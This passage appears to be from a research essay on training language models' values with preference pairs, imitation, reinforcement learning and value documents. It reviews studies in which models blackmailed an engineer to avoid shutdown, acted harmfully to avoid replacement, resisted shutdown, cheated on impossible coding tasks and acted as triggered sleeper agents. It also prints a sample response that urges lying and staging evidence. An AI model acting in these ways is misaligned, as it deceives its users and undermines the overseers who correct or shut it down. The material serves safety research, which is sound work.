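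Widening the quality gap between paired answers also seems to stop helping after a point. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made 21 preference datasets by pairing answers from larger and smaller Qwen models, and GPT-4o rated the answers' quality from 1 to 5. Models trained with DPO improved more as the average gap grew, but only up to about 0.55 points. The tests covered general abilities such as mathematics and coding, so the exact figure may not apply to morals.

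Another of their experiments shows how large an effect a very small difference can have. They trained Llama 3B on answers with different numbers of bold headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three headings | 6.1 |

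The model already wrote more headings than either answer in the pair had, yet training it to prefer three headings over two made it turn nearly every word into a heading. DPO pushed the model in the direction of the difference, far beyond the examples. Training on a moral dataset could overshoot in the same way. If the chosen responses always contain one more apology than the rejected ones, the model may start apologising in every sentence.

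Extreme responses have a further disadvantage in DPO. A model quickly learns to tell a saint's response from a poisoner's, so the pair soon stops contributing to training. The model may also learn only to avoid talk of poison, which would not help Todd's parents. But pairs can also be too similar. Geng and colleagues found that training a model to prefer answers from the largest Qwen model over those from the next two sizes down made it worse, and both answers became less likely during training. Razin and colleagues had the same problem when both responses were refusals. The most useful rejected response therefore probably conflicts clearly with the chosen one over a value but is otherwise unremarkable.

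### Rejecting an ordinary answer

The mildest rejected response is whatever the model would have written anyway, and Maiya and colleagues used such responses to train their characters. Training against this text can hardly teach the model harmful knowledge, because the model wrote it.

A smaller model can also write the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the score to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is tiny, but it came without any training answers better than the model's own. A smaller model from the same family is also unlikely to have learned a dangerous procedure that the larger one hasn't.

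For moral training, the developer still needs a better answer for the chosen half of each pair, usually from a stronger model or careful rewriting. The method also works less well as the model improves, because the model's ordinary answers become too close in quality to the chosen ones. And it can't correct a vice that the model seldom shows, such as that of Kolář's sleeper agent, which seldom misbehaved without its trigger.

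### Keeping the motive and removing the method

If the model rarely shows a vice, someone has to write the bad response. It can still be a reduced-detail response, which expresses the bad motive but omits the working procedure. For example, a poisoner's answer might express a willingness to kill and name a substance and a dose. DPO makes all of these words less likely, but a developer who wants to change the model's disposition mainly needs the words that express willingness. Removing the substance and the dose takes the harmful knowledge out of the file and keeps the moral disagreement.

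This is harder when the harmful answer shows no malice. Many dangerous answers are polite and businesslike, and are wrong only because they help with something harmful. If the rejected responses all gloat, the model may learn to avoid gloating but still give dangerous instructions in a neutral tone. Some of the rejected responses should therefore agree to help in an ordinary tone and then give an outline too general to use.

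The editing can also leave patterns in the text that the model learns instead of the morals. If a developer replaces every procedure with the word "removed", the model can lower its loss by avoiding that word. Deleting the steps makes the rejected responses shorter, which could teach the model to prefer long answers. Replacing the steps with false ones keeps the length but isn't clearly safe, since training on false biology often raised the filtered models' test scores in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

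The evidence for this approach is indirect. The pairs in *Value Drifts* changed a model's stance without including any procedures, which suggests that changing values doesn't require them. But those pairs were about political opinions, and refusing to help a poisoner may depend more on recognising the details of the request. The developer can keep such details in the prompt, which DPO doesn't train the model to write or avoid.

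### Training on good responses alone

Training a model to imitate good responses requires no rejected responses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used this approach to correct a serious fault in Claude Sonnet 4. The fault appeared in fictional workplace scenarios that gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model learned that the engineer about to shut it down was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Across three kinds of scenario, it took the unethical option 22 percent of the time.

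The researchers generated many similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved well, but the rate only fell to 15 percent. They then generated transcripts with extra instructions about matters such as honesty, rules and human oversight, and deleted the instructions before training. The responses in these transcripts tended to explain why the unethical option was wrong, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

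| Training data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the conversations in the last row, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. They resembled the test least but were by far the most efficient training data. They also improved the model's results on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the model made unethical choices 19 percent of the time.

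Explanations probably help because a good action alone could follow from many rules. A model that ignores the engineer's affair might be acting on principle or just continuing with its email task. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tests the idea on three simple behaviours in 4-billion-parameter models and also reports better generalisation when the training includes the reason. One of the behaviours was resisting shutdown, so reasons may help bad behaviours generalise as well as good ones.

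Good responses of this kind often mention the evil option. In one training transcript, the model considers altering performance data and calls it falsification. Training a model on such a response is much safer than training it to imitate a bad response with a warning attached, because the condemnation is part of the same reasoning. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that models learned a negation much better when it was in the same sentence as the claim it negated.

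The contrast can also come from the prompt. In one variant, Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to be ruthless before the well-behaved responses, and this reduced misalignment further. The data contained no evil responses, and the model learned to behave well despite the instruction.

The main work is writing responses good enough to imitate, which takes a capable model and several rounds of revision. Duan and colleagues' Alpaca model lost general knowledge when it was trained to imitate safe responses, but not when it was trained with DPO. Kutasov and colleagues compared sets of good responses only with one another, not with preference pairs, so it isn't clear how much rejected responses would have added.

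### Rewarding good conduct against written criteria

Reinforcement learning can discourage bad conduct without anyone writing an example of it. The developer writes criteria for a good answer, the model writes answers, and a grader scores them, so any bad text comes from the model itself.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a large test of this approach, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al.). The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that test these traits in 12 fields. In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a trial that the assistant cited earlier. Under the grading criteria, the assistant should clearly retract the claim and not invent another citation.

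These conversations made up 5 percent of the reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the other 95 percent. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same computing power, but trained only on the standard mixture. On new conversations about the traits, the model trained on these conversations scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406.

The researchers then ran 53 other evaluations, covering deception, cheating on programming tasks, safety and health advice. The trained model did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

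A second model received beneficial examples only from health conversations, again as 5 percent of its data. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Fourteen of the improvements and one decline were significant. On programming tasks that are impossible to pass honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This spread of good behavior from health examples to other areas is the counterpart of emergent misalignment from bad medical advice, and producing it did not require training on such advice.

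The gains came from the reward criteria. Merely putting a model in morally difficult situations apparently teaches it little. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by training another model on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven.

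The trained model also refused more often. It refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline, and 2.7 percent in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5 percent. These refusals don't explain the gains, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only the cases that both models answered. The gains were smaller in realistic conditions, averaging 3.6 points on 16 evaluations that used data from real ChatGPT conversations.

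The researchers also fine-tuned the trained model on bad medical advice to test whether its good conduct would last. The table shows how far its scores fell, with higher scores meaning better conduct. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Comparison model | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, a test of health advice | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
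| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about goals and preferences | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model with beneficial traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute this difference to the traits. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so a long run on ordinary mathematics and coding tasks might have given the same protection. A fair comparison would have used the baseline from the earlier tests.

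This objection doesn't apply to their test with hostile prompts, which used that baseline. When a prompt told the models to give harmful medical guidance, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336.

Rewarding conduct takes more computing power than DPO and depends on a grader that is hard to fool. It also can't discourage a vice that never appears during training, so a few written examples may still be worthwhile for a vice that is rare and serious.

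### Documents about values before fine-tuning

A developer can also explain good values to a model before showing it demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discuss a written description of the intended behaviour, then on examples of that behaviour.

In their clearest illustration, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same examples of an assistant preferring some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, one copy had trained on documents that explained these preferences as coming from valuing affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as coming from valuing American things. The first copy then favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The documents had determined which value each copy learned from the same examples.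 Moral training has the same ambiguity, since Todd's pair could be about parents, phones or consideration in general.

The method also worked on a more serious problem. In this test, a model acting as a company's email assistant discovers that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. Training on the documents and then on good examples reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on good examples that included written-out reasoning reduced the rate to 48 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and 14 percent in Qwen3-32B. With enough of these reasoned examples, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

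*Alignment Pretraining* used stories and articles about AI systems in high-stakes situations. Documents about well-behaved systems made up about 1 percent of the training text and reduced the share of misaligned choices in two-option questions from 45 to 9 percent. Removing most discussion of AI from the data reduced it only to 31 percent. The good documents often describe a system that considers the bad option and rejects it, so they gave the model the contrast between good and bad conduct without training it to imitate the bad.

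The benefit remained after SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good documents chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Adding the documents in only the last 1 percent of the base model's training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. Adding them lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

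OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) was less encouraging. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same good documents, then gave it reasoning training in mathematics and coding. They trained a second model on documents about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. On questions like those in the documents, the models differed in the expected order. In chat evaluations, the models trained on good and bad documents performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

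Two differences between the experiments help reconcile the two companies' results. OpenAI deliberately did no safety training after training on the documents, while Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of good conduct and found that neither stage worked nearly as well alone. OpenAI's documents were also mostly stories about AI systems making choices, whereas Li and colleagues' explained the principles behind such choices. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness. Documents about values probably help a model learn from later moral training but are a poor substitute for it.

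### Learning from bad responses alone

In 2024, Duan and colleagues made the opposite choice and discarded the human-approved half of the data. They had found many of the preferred responses toxic, and they argued that people can identify bad responses more reliably than good ones. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), compares each rejected response with several answers from the model itself:

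$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\bar{\Delta} - \alpha\,\Delta_l\big)$$

As in the DPO loss, each Δ is a change in log-probability since preference training began. $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change for the model's own answers, usually 11, and $\Delta_l$ is the change for the rejected response. The constant α plays the same role for the rejected response as β does for the model's own answers. Without the model's own answers, the loss could keep falling as long as the rejected text became less likely, regardless of how the rest of the model's writing changed.

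| Training of Alpaca-7B | Harmfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.36 |
| Only making the bad responses less likely | 1.21 |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | −1.02 |
| D2O | −4.27 |
| D2O without moral instructions when generating answers | 1.09 |

D2O reduced harm far more than DPO did and kept the model's general knowledge, although the model's answers became somewhat less helpful. But the method still relied heavily on good text. The model wrote answers to compare with the human-labelled evil text, under instructions that included moral ones, and the last row shows that almost all of the benefit disappeared without them.

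The original reason for D2O has weakened. Good responses were expensive and unreliable then, but Claude can now revise its own responses against a constitution well enough for developers to train on them. D2O needs human-labelled evil text and discards the human-approved text, which is the opposite of what a developer worried about harmful content would want.

### Rewriting one pair

To see what a reduced-detail response looks like, suppose the prompt is from someone who ate a flatmate's birthday cake and wants to know what to tell her.

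| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| Chosen | Tell her tonight, before she finds the empty box. Apologise, and offer to replace the cake in time for the party. She was counting on it, and a made-up story would leave her with no cake and a flatmate she can't trust. |
| Rejected, original | Blame the dog. Wipe icing on its muzzle, leave the box on its side by the counter with crumbs leading to its bed, and text her a photo at lunchtime so that you seem to have just found it. |
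| Rejected, rewritten | Blame the dog. She'll believe you, and nobody stays angry with a dog. Don't offer to replace the cake, because that would look guilty. She was counting on it, but her party is her problem, and you need to protect yourself. |

The original mostly explains how to fake evidence, which is harmless here but wouldn't be if the user had damaged something more important than a cake. The rewritten version drops the icing, the crumbs and the photo. It keeps the lie and adds the selfish reasoning behind it, so it contradicts the chosen response more directly.

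The rewritten response is almost exactly as long as the chosen one, and both mention the flatmate's disappointment and replacing the cake, so the model can't tell them apart by length or topic. But it gets less practice in rejecting staged evidence. If that matters, the developer can add a pair in which the user describes the staging in the prompt and the chosen response objects to it.

For a dangerous subject, the developer should also check that the rewriting worked. An expert, or a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, could attempt a harmless version of the task with and without the rejected response. If the rejected response makes the task easier, it still contains too much of the procedure.

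### Testing the model before and after

To find out whether the evil text taught a model anything, a developer should test the model's knowledge separately from its disposition, because a model may refuse a question even when it knows the answer. If the model answers correctly, it may have already known the answer before it was trained on the evil text.

Invented details are the safest way to test for new knowledge. The developer adds a made-up fact to some of the rejected responses, such as the name of a bakery that doesn't exist, and prepares several similar names that appear nowhere in the data. Let $\Delta(z)$ be the change in the log-probability of a name $z$ from before the training to after it. For a planted name $a$ and unused names $b_1$ to $b_n$, the measure is

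$$S = \Delta(a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta(b_i)$$

If DPO lowers the planted name's log-probability by 9 and that of the unused names by an average of 2, $S$ is −7. The planted name has become about 1,100 times less likely relative to the others, so the model has stored the name while learning to avoid it. A score near zero, averaged over many names, would give no sign that the model had stored them. The developer should repeat the measurement with unrelated prompts, where a clearly positive score would mean that the name had started to leak.

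Stored details may appear only after further training, as they did in Roger's experiment. To check, the developer can fine-tune the model to write half of the planted names and measure whether the other half also become more likely. The developer should fine-tune an untouched copy of the model in the same way for comparison.

To test for real dangerous knowledge, the developer can give both copies an exam such as WMDP-Bio. Comparing the probabilities they assign to the possible answers is better than asking them directly, because moral training may make a model refuse questions it could answer. The exam can only detect a broad gain in knowledge, so the developer still needs the planted details to check whether the model learned one specific procedure.

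Disposition tests should measure conduct in situations unlike the training pairs. OpenAI's evaluations include a blackmail scenario, impossible programming tasks and real conversations in which earlier models had been deceptive. Disposition tests should also include harmless requests, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. The test scenarios must stay out of the training data. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios resembling their test, it improved on that test but not on broader measures of misconduct. Even varied tests have limits, and Anthropic describes evaluations such as Petri, its automated auditing tool, as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

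The developer should then fine-tune the model on a small set of bad advice and run the disposition tests again. The comparison model needs the same amount of extra training on ordinary data to avoid the problem in OpenAI's study.

The most informative comparison would train four copies of one model: one on ordinary data, one on only the chosen responses, one on pairs with reduced detail, and one on the original pairs. The original pairs should contain invented procedures, so that the experiment doesn't teach the model real, dangerous ones. If the copy trained on reduced detail behaves as well as the one trained on the original pairs, the developer can delete the procedures. If the copy trained on only the chosen responses behaves just as well, the developer can also delete the rejected responses.
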